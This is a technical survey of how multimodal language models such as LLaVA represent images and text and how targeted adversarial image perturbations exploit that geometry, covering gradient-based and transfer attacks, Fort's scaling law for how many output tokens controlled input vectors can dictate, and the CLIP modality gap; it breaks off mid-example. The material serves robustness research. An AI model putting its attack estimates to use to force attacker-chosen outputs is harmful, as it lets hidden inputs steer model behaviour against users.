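# The geometry of multimodal language models' internal representations and targeted adversarial attacks

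## How multimodal models represent images and text, and what a targeted attack is

A multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM) is a language model that takes images, audio or video as well as text. If someone attaches a photograph of a receipt and asks for the total, the model turns both the photograph and the question into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and all its later computation is arithmetic on those vectors. The vectors that a model computes for an input at some layer are its hidden representation of that input. Vectors have lengths, and angles and distances between them, so the representations of many inputs have a geometry. For example, photographs may lie in one region and sentences in another. A small step in one direction may change the output a great deal, while an equal step in another direction changes almost nothing.

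An adversarial attack makes a small change to a model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that wrong output beforehand, such as a particular false total when the model reads a receipt. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do. Most of the evidence concerns images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, of which 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio.

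### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it is public and its parts are simple. It is a vision-language model, meaning a multimodal LLM that takes images as well as text. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, a small network called a projector that fits those vectors to the language model's input, and a language model called Vicuna.

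The model receives an image as a grid of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers. The vision encoder, a pretrained network called CLIP, divides the grid into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. *Imp* (2024) gives the total as 576 squares, or 24 × 24. The encoder's layers also pass information between squares, so the vector for a square on a dog's ear depends on the rest of the dog. In the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projector then converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, the length of the language model's word vectors. These longer vectors, called visual tokens, form one sequence with the vectors for the words of the question. The language model transforms the sequence layer by layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The model outputs a word, adds it to the sequence and repeats the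 process.

For the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler projector in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, a single matrix W. It computes the visual tokens as H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image–caption pairs, to make the correct caption more probable given the visual tokens. Then they trained W and the language model together, with the encoder still frozen.

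The training objective rewards good captions but doesn't require a visual token to match any word's vector, so visual tokens can occupy points in the language model's input space that don't correspond to any word. They are still confined to a slice of that space with at most 1,024 dimensions, because the matrix that produces them maps 1,024 numbers to 5,120. Since the encoder stays frozen during training, LLaVA's encoder is identical to the public CLIP encoder, and an attacker can download an exact copy of the model's first stage.

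More recent models mostly keep this layout but connect the encoder to the language model in more complex ways. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*), a two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. Other small networks take vectors from three levels of the encoder and add them to the hidden representations in the first three layers of the language model, so a change to the pixels reaches the language model at several depths.

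Some models have no separate image encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model maps raw squares of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model's input space with one matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters, which replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched families of models with and without encoders and found that the early language-model layers take over the encoder's role. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 4 12B, whose output depends strongly on the vectors at image positions up to layer 22. In Chameleon, that dependence starts to fade between layers 8 and 11. An analysis of an encoder-free model's visual geometry therefore has to look inside the language model, at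 a depth that differs from one model to the next.

### Where the geometry lies

Three places along this route come up often in work on attacks: the shared embedding space of a contrastive encoder such as CLIP, the space just after the projector, and the hidden layers of the language model.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together on 400 million image–text pairs. Each encoder condenses a whole input into one final vector, its embedding, and a linear map takes the embeddings of both into a common space. There the measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

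cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on their lengths, so one can picture every embedding as a point on the surface of a sphere.

The training objective is a contrastive loss. Take a batch of N pairs and write sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The true pairs are the N similarities sᵢᵢ; the other N² − N combinations are mismatches. The loss is

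L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm is the log-probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all captions in the batch, and the right-hand one is the log-probability of picking the right image for caption i out of all images in the batch. Training makes both as large as possible. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

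The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities of captions. Training adjusts τ along with the model's other parameters, starting at 0.07 and never going below 0.01. When τ is 0.01, a caption with an advantage of 0.05 in cosine similarity is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as another. When τ is 0.07, the same advantage makes it only about twice as probable. An attacker does not have to change the angle of an embedding very much to change which caption a low-temperature model finds most probable.

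The loss also depends only on relative similarity. A caption has to be closer to its image than other captions are, but the two can still be far apart. Image embeddings and text embeddings can therefore occupy separate regions of the sphere (the modality gap) while the loss stays low.

Some applications use only the shared space. Radford and colleagues classify an image by embedding the names of the candidate classes as text and choosing the one nearest to the image embedding, so an attacker who moves the image embedding closest to "ambulance" changes the label to "ambulance". LLaVA's projector instead takes the grid of 576 vectors from around the encoder's last layer, and doesn't use the single embedding in the shared space that CLIP compares with captions. Nearly all the same layers produce the grid and the single embedding, which is a reason to expect an attack on one to disturb the other,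 but doesn't guarantee that the other will also take on the meaning the attacker chose.

A text position can hold only the vectors of the vocabulary, about 262,000 of them in Gemma 4, while an image position just after the projector can hold a continuum of vectors. Small changes to pixels move the image vector smoothly through that continuum.

Image and text information mix in the language model's hidden layers. Directions in these layers can represent abstract properties, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. An attacker who wants to influence the model's behaviour, and not just its perception, has to affect these layers.

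### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the image and δ the change that the attacker adds to it. The perturbation budget ε caps the largest change to any one pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels for each colour value, so on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each value move by one level. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels that change, and results under one budget do not convert directly into results under another.

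Jain and colleagues define an untargeted attack as a search for the δ within the budget that maximises a loss between the model's output and the correct output, and a targeted attack as a search for the δ that minimises a loss between the model's output and the attacker's chosen one. Much of the work on geometry moves the target inward, from the output to a representation:

minimise d( f(x + δ), t ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

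Here f maps an image to its representation at one of the places above, t is the representation the attacker wants, and d is a distance, often one minus the cosine similarity. The target t might be the embedding of a caption or the representation of a different image.

How hard this is depends heavily on f. A CLIP embedding has several hundred coordinates, while the image has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, so the attacker has far more values to adjust than coordinates to match. Matching all 576 encoder vectors of another image exactly would require satisfying 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 conditions with 338,688 pixel values, even before the budget limits how much those values can change. Attackers don't need an exact match, only one close enough that the later layers produce the intended words. A small distance d therefore doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Studies report an attack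 success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion, which can range from "the embedding is nearest to the target" to "the model writes the target sentence".

Attackers usually search for δ using gradients. The gradient measures how a tiny increase in each pixel value would change the distance to the target. The attacker adjusts δ in small steps that reduce this distance and trims δ back whenever it exceeds the budget.

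Computing that gradient requires the model's parameters, which the attacker has in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can use the model only through a commercial interface. They can send many queries and learn from the answers, or compute δ on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the real one. Using a surrogate works only if the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds on the real model. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest allowed partial access or tested several settings.

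### Why small changes can have large effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the classic explanation of why even a change of one colour level per pixel can affect a model's output. The explanation requires only a linear score.

Suppose a model scores an image by w · x, the sum of each pixel value times a weight. Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. Under the budget ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the best the attacker can do is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score moves by

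ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If coin flips choose the signs instead, the terms mostly cancel. The change averages zero, and its typical size (standard deviation) is ε times the Euclidean norm of w, ε √(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The sum of their absolute values is then about nσ√(2/π) and their Euclidean norm is about σ√n, so the ratio of the sum to the norm is about √(2n/π). A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, so an aligned perturbation moves the score about 310 times as far as random noise of the same visible strength. For the 28 × 28 greyscale digits of the MNIST dataset, n = 784 and the ratio is only about 22.

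The ratio's exact value depends on the Gaussian assumption, but for any weights it lies between 1, when a single pixel carries all the weight, and √n, here 388, when every weight has the same size. Higher dimension therefore helps the attacker only to the extent that the weight is spread over many inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Aligned perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is large, a quarter of the full pixel range, as one might expect when n is small. In one example on GoogLeNet, a deep network for colour photographs, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label. They also trained a network deeper than the linear model with random ±ε noise, which reduced its error rate on aligned examples only from 89.4% to 86.2%, whereas training on aligned examples reduced it to 17.9%.

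The argument can also be made using the distance from x to a linear decision boundary, which is |w · x| / ‖w‖. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this distance to state when small adversarial perturbations exist. In high dimension, a randomly oriented w is nearly perpendicular to any given x, so the distance is typically around ‖x‖/√n. For n = 150,528, this is about a quarter of one per cent of the image vector's length.

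Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of the linear argument applies to them. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures at initialisation, before any training, the sum of the absolute gradient values grows as the square root of the input dimension, as expected from the linear argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against the linear account. It examined trained networks along straight lines through input space and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the function, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along random ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports another objection, that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

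I think that the function isn't linear over the whole perturbation and that attacks don't require it to be. Gradient search recomputes the gradient after each small step, so the function only has to be roughly linear within each step.

The same approximation applies to targeted attacks. For small δ, f(x + δ) is close to f(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the pixels. A perturbation δ therefore changes t · f, the component along a target direction t, by approximately (Jᵀt) · δ. This is a linear score with weights w = Jᵀt, so the argument above applies. The largest first-order gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Jᵀt, which can vary widely between targets.

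Other general explanations concern the training data. According to one, classifiers learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the training images but that a tiny change can reverse. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* describes the best evidence for this, an experiment in which researchers train a working classifier on nothing but adversarial examples. That result would be hard to explain if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

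*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) lists another explanation: adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy. Training constrains a network's behaviour in that region but does little to constrain it elsewhere. This cannot be the only cause. For a synthetic high-dimensional dataset, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound, which holds for any model, relating the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. On that dataset, even a model with a very small error rate has errors close to typical points.

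All these accounts concern neural networks in general, and they mostly address whether a small change to the input can produce some wrong answer. They don't explain why an attacker can reach one chosen answer but not another. Each of the following sections examines whether one geometric property of multimodal models makes targeted attacks easier or harder.

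## How many output words a controlled input vector can determine

An image classifier with 1,000 labels can give only 999 wrong answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token replies. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) studied how much of such a reply an attacker can dictate by changing the vectors at a few input positions. By counting dimensions, he predicted that the number of output tokens an attacker can fix is proportional to the number of input coordinates they control. His experiments used text-only models.

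The space of inputs can be divided into regions, one for each possible output. When there are few outputs and many input dimensions, all the regions can meet near a typical point, so a small change to the input in the right direction can produce any output. When there are far more outputs than dimensions, most regions must lie away from that point. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues concerns how far a perturbation can move one score, whereas this argument concerns how many outputs the attacker can choose between. Language models are convenient for testing this argument because an experimenter can vary both the number of controlled positions and the length of the target.

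### Counting the bits

Suppose the attacker controls the vectors at a input positions. Each vector has d coordinates and the computer stores each coordinate in p bits. The attacker may control only a fraction f of the coordinates, so the number of bits under their control is

B_in = f · a · d · p

On the output side, the attacker wants to fix t tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits. Fort also let one perturbation work on n different texts at once, with a different target for each, which multiplies the number of output bits by n:

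B_out = n · t · log₂V

He assumed that fixing one output bit takes χ input bits, and called χ the attack resistance. The longest target the attacker can fix is then the one for which B_in = χ · B_out. Solving for t gives

t_max = κ · f · a / n, where κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V)

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that one fully controlled position can determine. If every input bit determined one output bit, χ would be 1.

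In a small model with d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,000, the vector at one position holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. It can therefore take 2⁸¹⁹² values, while a word there can take only 50,000, or about 2^15.6. With χ = 20, controlling one position would fix about 26 output tokens (κ = 8,192 / (20 × 15.6)). Controlling four positions would fix about 105, and controlling half the coordinates at one position would fix about 13.

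The value of χ has to come from experiments, but the theory predicts that t_max grows linearly with a and that reducing f or raising n has the same effect as reducing a. It also predicts that κ grows linearly with d if χ is the same for all models.

### What the experiments found

Fort tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each trial he drew one random string of tokens as the context and another as the target. He then used gradients to search for vectors to add to the embeddings of the first *a* context tokens. The attack succeeded if the model's most probable next token matched the target at every step. He defined t_max as the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%.

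For Pythia-1.4B, t_max rose linearly with the number of controlled positions, and eight positions were enough to fix about 1,000 tokens. Twelve combinations of a, f and n fell along the same line. The other models also showed the linear relation, with different slopes:

| Model | Parameters | Dimension d | Output tokens per position κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
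| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

The evidence that t_max is proportional to a is much better than the evidence that χ is a constant. Fort's summary describes χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, which is roughly true of the Pythia family, but Phi-1 has a χ of 49. Three of the models have the same dimension, 2,048, but their multipliers are 128, 78 and 43.

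The value of χ also depends on p, which only reflects the storage format. For all these models, p is 16 and log₂V is close to 16, so the two nearly cancel and χ nearly equals d/κ. "Twenty input bits per output bit" therefore means about twenty coordinates per output token. Fort suspected that the models don't use all 16 bits. If only 8 mattered, χ would be half as large.

The 50% threshold is also ambiguous. Fort describes the success rate in his text as the share of attacks that succeed, but in the captions to his curves as the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly. If the captions are right, the model gets half the tokens wrong in a target of length t_max.

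To compare vectors with words, Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens in a 40-token context. It took about 12 replaced tokens to fix one output token, 17 to fix two and 33 to fix four. On average each replaced token fixed 0.12 output tokens, while each controlled vector fixed 24, about 200 times as many. The predicted ratio is dp/log₂V, or about 500. Measured in bits, the resistance χ was 8.3 for tokens and 21.7 for vectors, so a bit of word choice had more effect than a bit of a vector. Fort attributes this to the model's training, in which the inputs were always words. His search chose the replacements one position at a time and could have missed better combinations, so the true resistance to word attacks may be lower than 8.3. A text-only interface still gives a model considerable protection, because a word contains so few bits.

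The controlled vector's influence weakened slowly with distance. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 random tokens between the vector and the start of the target made no visible difference to κ. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector could still fix about 8 output tokens, a third of the original number.

### The perturbations had no size limit

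Fort didn't cap the size of the perturbations and left size-limited ones for future work. An attacker who can add a vector of any size to a word's vector can turn it into any other vector. The experiments behind the law therefore measured how much text a freely chosen vector can specify. They don't show how much text a small change to an existing vector can specify.

One would also expect a linear law if each position had a fixed storage capacity. Fort took his results as support for the view that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between input and output dimensions. The results are compatible with that view, but without a limit on the size of the perturbations, they can't show whether the region of inputs that produces a chosen output lies close to an ordinary input.

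### What later work confirmed and revised

Researchers have since run nearly the same experiment to study text compression. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model, placed one trainable vector at the start of its input and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced a given text. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same approach. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as in Fort's law, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

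Fort counted log₂V bits for every output token, which is right only if the target is a random string. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity depends on how unpredictable the model finds the text. They measured this as cross-entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the text given the model's own predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B one vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from book text and 4,500 from random words, although the token counts differed by a factor of two. An attacker who wants a fluent sentence should therefore need fewer input bits per word than one who wants gibberish. (Fort's initial trials with natural language did not suggest a big difference, but he gives no numbers.)

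The newer results only partly support the dependence on d. Between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, d doubles from 2,048 to 4,096, and the uncertainty that one vector removes from random words also doubles, from 2,265 to 4,541 bits. But Pythia-1.4B has the same d as Llama-3.2-1B and can store only 139 tokens of random words, compared with 316 for Llama-3.2-1B. Pythia-2.8B also did worse than Pythia-1.4B on book text, as it had in Fort's experiments. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of pretraining. If they are right, a better-trained model gives the attacker more control per vector.

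Capacity also depends on the model's depth, which Fort's formula doesn't include. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut models down to their first few layers, repaired each with brief training, and measured how much text a single vector could make them reproduce. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. Its dimension was 4,096 in every case, so the fifteenfold difference must come from the layers that decode the vector.

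Tarasov and colleagues also found a weakness in the usual test of success. That test, used by Kuratov and colleagues, counts a text as stored if the model predicts 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. When the model writes freely, it has to continue from its own errors, and the remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, vectors with 99.1% accuracy on the usual test reproduced only 0.4% of the text in free writing. Capacities were still large when Tarasov and colleagues added tokens one at a time and required every one to be correct. Under that test, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens, the figure mentioned above.

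The measurements also depend on how well the search works. For Pythia-1.4B and the same collection of books, Kuratov and colleagues reached 160 tokens, and Tarasov and colleagues reached 430 under their stricter criterion. Parametrising the search differently raised the measured capacity of SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957. Measured capacities are therefore lower bounds, and any χ calculated from them is an upper bound, so a model may appear resistant only because the search was poor.

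*Progressive Cramming* also reports that equally good vectors for the same text were far apart and nearly perpendicular to one another, so an attacker has many possible vectors to aim for. In the example that Tarasov and colleagues plotted, however, the region around the solution where the text comes out almost perfectly shrank as the text got longer. This would be a problem for an attacker who works through an image, because they can only approximate the vector they want.

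### From free vectors to pixels

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the projector design as typical of current multimodal LLMs. This design lets someone who sends an image vary hundreds of input vectors continuously, which someone who sends text cannot do. Fort named two practical settings for his attack: multimodal models and systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors.

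Visual tokens lie far from word vectors. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports cosine similarities near zero between word vectors and visual tokens from 1,000 photographs, for LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, so the two sets are nearly perpendicular. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that visual tokens in models such as LLaVA are also much longer than word vectors. A vector whose direction or length would be unusual among words might therefore look ordinary at an image position.

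But an attacker who sends an image can change the vectors only by changing pixels, which pass through the vision encoder and the projector. Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much this limits the attacker. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens of 4,096 coordinates each. At 16 bits per coordinate, they can hold 576 × 4,096 × 16, or about 38 million bits. The image has only 338,688 pixel values. If each can change by up to 8 of its 255 levels in either direction, it has 17 possible values, or about 4.1 bits. That gives about 1.4 million bits for the whole image, 27 times fewer than the visual tokens could hold. Without a limit on changes to the image, each pixel value has 8 bits and the total is still only 2.7 million, so the pixels are the tighter limit in either case.

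That limit is still very generous. If χ is 20, an attacker who wants a particular sentence of 20 tokens, at 16 bits per token, needs 20 × 16 × 20 = 6,400 input bits. The image offers more than 200 times that many. Even the smallest possible budget, 1/255, allows three possibilities per pixel value and so offers about 540,000 bits. This count alone doesn't establish that any image could yield any short sentence under that budget, because Fort measured χ for vectors that the attacker sets directly. An attack on pixels also has to get through the encoder, and there is no reason to expect the same χ there.

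The encoder restricts which vectors the attacker can reach. *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) lists a projector for LLaVA that maps 1,024 dimensions to 4,096, so each visual token can vary independently in at most a quarter of its dimensions. The encoder also mixes information between the 576 tokens, so they do not vary independently of one another. A perturbation within the budget can move the tokens only a limited distance, further in some directions than in others. Attacks that aim for a chosen representation face the same restrictions. When a targeted attack on an image fails, it is more likely because the pixels could not produce a suitable vector than because they offered too few bits.

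Visual tokens may also differ in how much they matter. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides them into "sink", "dead" and "alive" tokens, and finds that a single alive token can carry several attributes of the image. Multiplying one token's capacity by 576 therefore probably overestimates the capacity the model uses, but an attacker could gain more from controlling a few well-chosen positions than their number suggests.

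*Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* (Jeong and Song, WACV 2026) examines how a projected image vector affects the words a model produces. In LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2, Jeong and Song compared the projected vectors with the model's word vectors, tested how sensitive the output was to different subspaces, and applied controlled perturbations. In all three models, the projected vectors pointed in similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and varied mainly along a few dimensions.

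Ordinary images therefore use far fewer than d dimensions, as though f in Fort's formula were well below 1. But the cone may not confine an attacker, because it describes where ordinary images land, and a perturbed image may land outside it.

Jeong and Song also found that the influence of the image vector depends on the architecture. In some models it rigidly constrains the output, and in others the language model can largely override it. The same control over the image vector should determine fewer output words when the language model can override it. A value of χ measured on one multimodal model is therefore a poor predictor of the value for another, even if both have the same number of visual tokens and the same dimension.

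## The separation between image and text embeddings

When photographs and captions share one CLIP search index, a search with a photograph returns other photographs first, and the matching caption hardly ever appears in the top ten results. Sharma and Saxena (2026) measured this for CLIP and SigLIP, a similar pair of encoders, in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*. The average score was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant results near the top.

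The modality gap is the separation between image and text embeddings. It leaves a photograph closer to unrelated photographs than to its own caption. Researchers usually measure the gap by the length of the gap vector Δ, which is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a length of 0.82 for CLIP, whose embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. They found similar gaps in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

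Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that a narrower gap between image and text embeddings makes CLIP-like models more robust to noise in the embeddings being searched. This robustness does not protect against attacks on the query image, such as altering it to bring its embedding closer to that of the caption "ambulance".

### Why the two regions separate

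Part of the gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of 5,000 embeddings from each of three encoders. The averages were 0.56 for ResNet, an image network, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. The average would be about 0 if the embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, so each encoder's embeddings occupy only a narrow cone. In 512 dimensions, a cone of this width covers less than 1/2⁵¹² of the sphere's surface.

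Liang and colleagues call this the cone effect. It comes mainly from the non-linear functions between layers. Random networks without these functions showed little of the effect, while two layers with a sigmoid function reached an average similarity of 0.99. Neither training nor the data causes it, since an untrained ResNet also had an average similarity of 0.99, and random noise as input also produced a cone. The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights, and 25 initialisations of the same network produced 25 distinct cones for the same data. CLIP's two encoders start from different weights, so their embeddings start in different cones.

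Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch to test whether training brings the cones together. The gap between the cones widened in both, even though the contrastive loss rewards similarity between an image and its caption. In the first model, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings before training to reduce the gap to 0.04, and it grew to 0.75. Initialisation therefore explains only part of the gap.

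Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the other suspected causes of the gap. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and moved the two cones of embeddings together before training. After 1,200 epochs the loss was zero and the centres were only slightly apart (0.06 on their measure), but a linear classifier could still identify with perfect accuracy which encoder had produced each embedding. They concluded that the loss function itself creates a gap.

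Another proposed cause is information imbalance, meaning that an image contains more detail than its caption and one caption can suit many images. Chowers and colleagues attribute this account to Schrodi and colleagues (2025) and argue against it with an example of two images that share a caption. They conclude that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But the loss they write down depends only on the difference between the two image–caption distances, so it is equally low whenever both images are equally far from the caption, at any distance. Their derivative seems to omit one of two equal repulsive terms. The example therefore doesn't rule out information imbalance as a cause.

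Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, argue that the gap is useful. They examined the embeddings before CLIP rescales them to length 1. Image and text embeddings each lie in a thin ellipsoidal shell, and neither shell is centred on the origin. The image embeddings' average distance from the centre of their shell was 7.59, with a variance of only 0.19. Two of the 512 coordinates were enough to separate all the images from all the captions in their dataset.

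They explain the off-centre position by a flaw in the training signal. A caption for an ordinary street scene may suit several images in a batch, but training counts all except one as wrong. A vector that points in nearly the same direction as its modality's mean is about equally similar to everything, which reduces the penalty for such false mismatches. Levi and Gilboa found that common scenes do lie closer to the mean direction than unusual ones. (Vectors there are also candidates for hubs, the points that are near neighbours of unusually many others.)

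A common-looking photograph may have an unusual caption, and separate regions let each lie at a suitable distance from the mean of its own modality. As evidence, Levi and Gilboa shifted the image embeddings towards and away from the origin and found that the spread of typicality was most similar between images and captions close to the trained position. This result fits the purpose they propose for the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap arose for that reason.

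A more direct mechanism comes from Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. At a low temperature τ, the loss for one image is approximately

(highest similarity to any caption − similarity to the correct caption) / τ

This loss is zero if the correct caption ranks first. Otherwise, it is the margin of the error divided by τ, or 100 times the margin at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01. A network that can't rank every pair correctly can still reduce its loss by moving all the similarities closer together without changing the ranking. The captions then form a tight cluster at some distance from the image.

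Mager and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two encoders that started from identical weights. At τ = 0.01, the centres of the two encoders' embeddings moved 0.75 apart. At τ = 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and a linear classifier barely beat chance at telling the two sets of embeddings apart.

### How training keeps the gap perpendicular

Chowers and colleagues explain why a gap that exists at the start survives training, and why it ends up at right angles to the differences within each modality. Write yᵢ for the embedding of image i and xᵢ for that of its caption. At each step, gradient descent moves yᵢ in the direction

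(xᵢ − yᵢ) − ½ Σₖ [p(i|k) + p(k|i)] (xₖ − yᵢ)

p(k|i) is the probability the model assigns to caption k given image i, and p(i|k) is the probability it assigns to image i given caption k. The term before the sum pulls the image toward its own caption, and the sum pushes it away from all the captions, most strongly from those that are likely matches according to the model's probabilities.

The attraction has weight 1. The probabilities p(k|i) add up to 1 over all captions, so the repulsion has total weight ½(1 + Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the sum of p(i|k) over all captions k. If image i has a higher total probability across the captions than the average image, Sᵢ is above 1 and the repulsion outweighs the attraction.

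Suppose the images and captions start as two tight clusters far apart. All the captions then lie in nearly the same direction from any image, and the step for image i is approximately −½(1 − Sᵢ)Δ. An image slightly closer to the captions than the others has Sᵢ above 1 and moves away from them, while an image slightly further away has Sᵢ below 1 and moves towards them. Both move towards the centre of the image cluster, which therefore flattens along the gap direction (Theorem 3.1). This effect outweighs the other terms only if the squared length of the gap is large compared with the temperature, which is true at CLIP's final temperature but not at a temperature near 1.

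The gap can stop changing once both clusters are flat, meaning that all captions have the same coordinate a along the gap direction and all images have the same coordinate b. The attraction then contributes a − b along this direction, and the repulsion subtracts ½(1 + Sᵢ)(a − b). If every Sᵢ is 1, the two cancel. Training continues to align images with captions in all other directions but leaves a and b unchanged. The gap vector is then the same for every pair and perpendicular to every difference between two images or two captions (Theorem 3.2).

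The theorem requires every Sᵢ to be 1 at all later steps, and likewise for the captions. In simulations that moved the points directly, without an encoder, Chowers and colleagues found that this condition became approximately true late in training but could fail early on. In one simulation, the clusters were completely flat at the start, yet the gap closed because the first few steps made them uneven again. The gap also closed at temperatures of 1 and above.

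A simulated gap that started at zero stayed there at every temperature, but Liang et al., Fahim et al. and Mager et al. all observed a gap in encoders that grew from almost nothing. The analysis by Chowers et al. therefore explains how training preserves a gap, while the analysis by Mager et al. may explain how one forms in networks that can't rank every pair correctly.

### Noise in the captions

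Chowers and colleagues define robustness for a search in which a query from one modality looks for its nearest neighbour in the other. Let Y be the set of queries, X the set being searched, and ε random noise added to X. Robustness is the probability that the nearest neighbour stays the same:

Rob = P( NN(y, X) = NN(y, X + ε) )

When CLIP classifies an image, the query is the image and X contains the embeddings of the class names. A wrong label that stays the same counts as robust, so the measure captures consistency rather than accuracy.

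In a two-dimensional example where embeddings are not rescaled to length 1, two captions lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and an image lies at y = (−0.5, g). The horizontal axis represents the difference in meaning, and g is the width of the gap. The image is nearer to the left-hand caption for every g.

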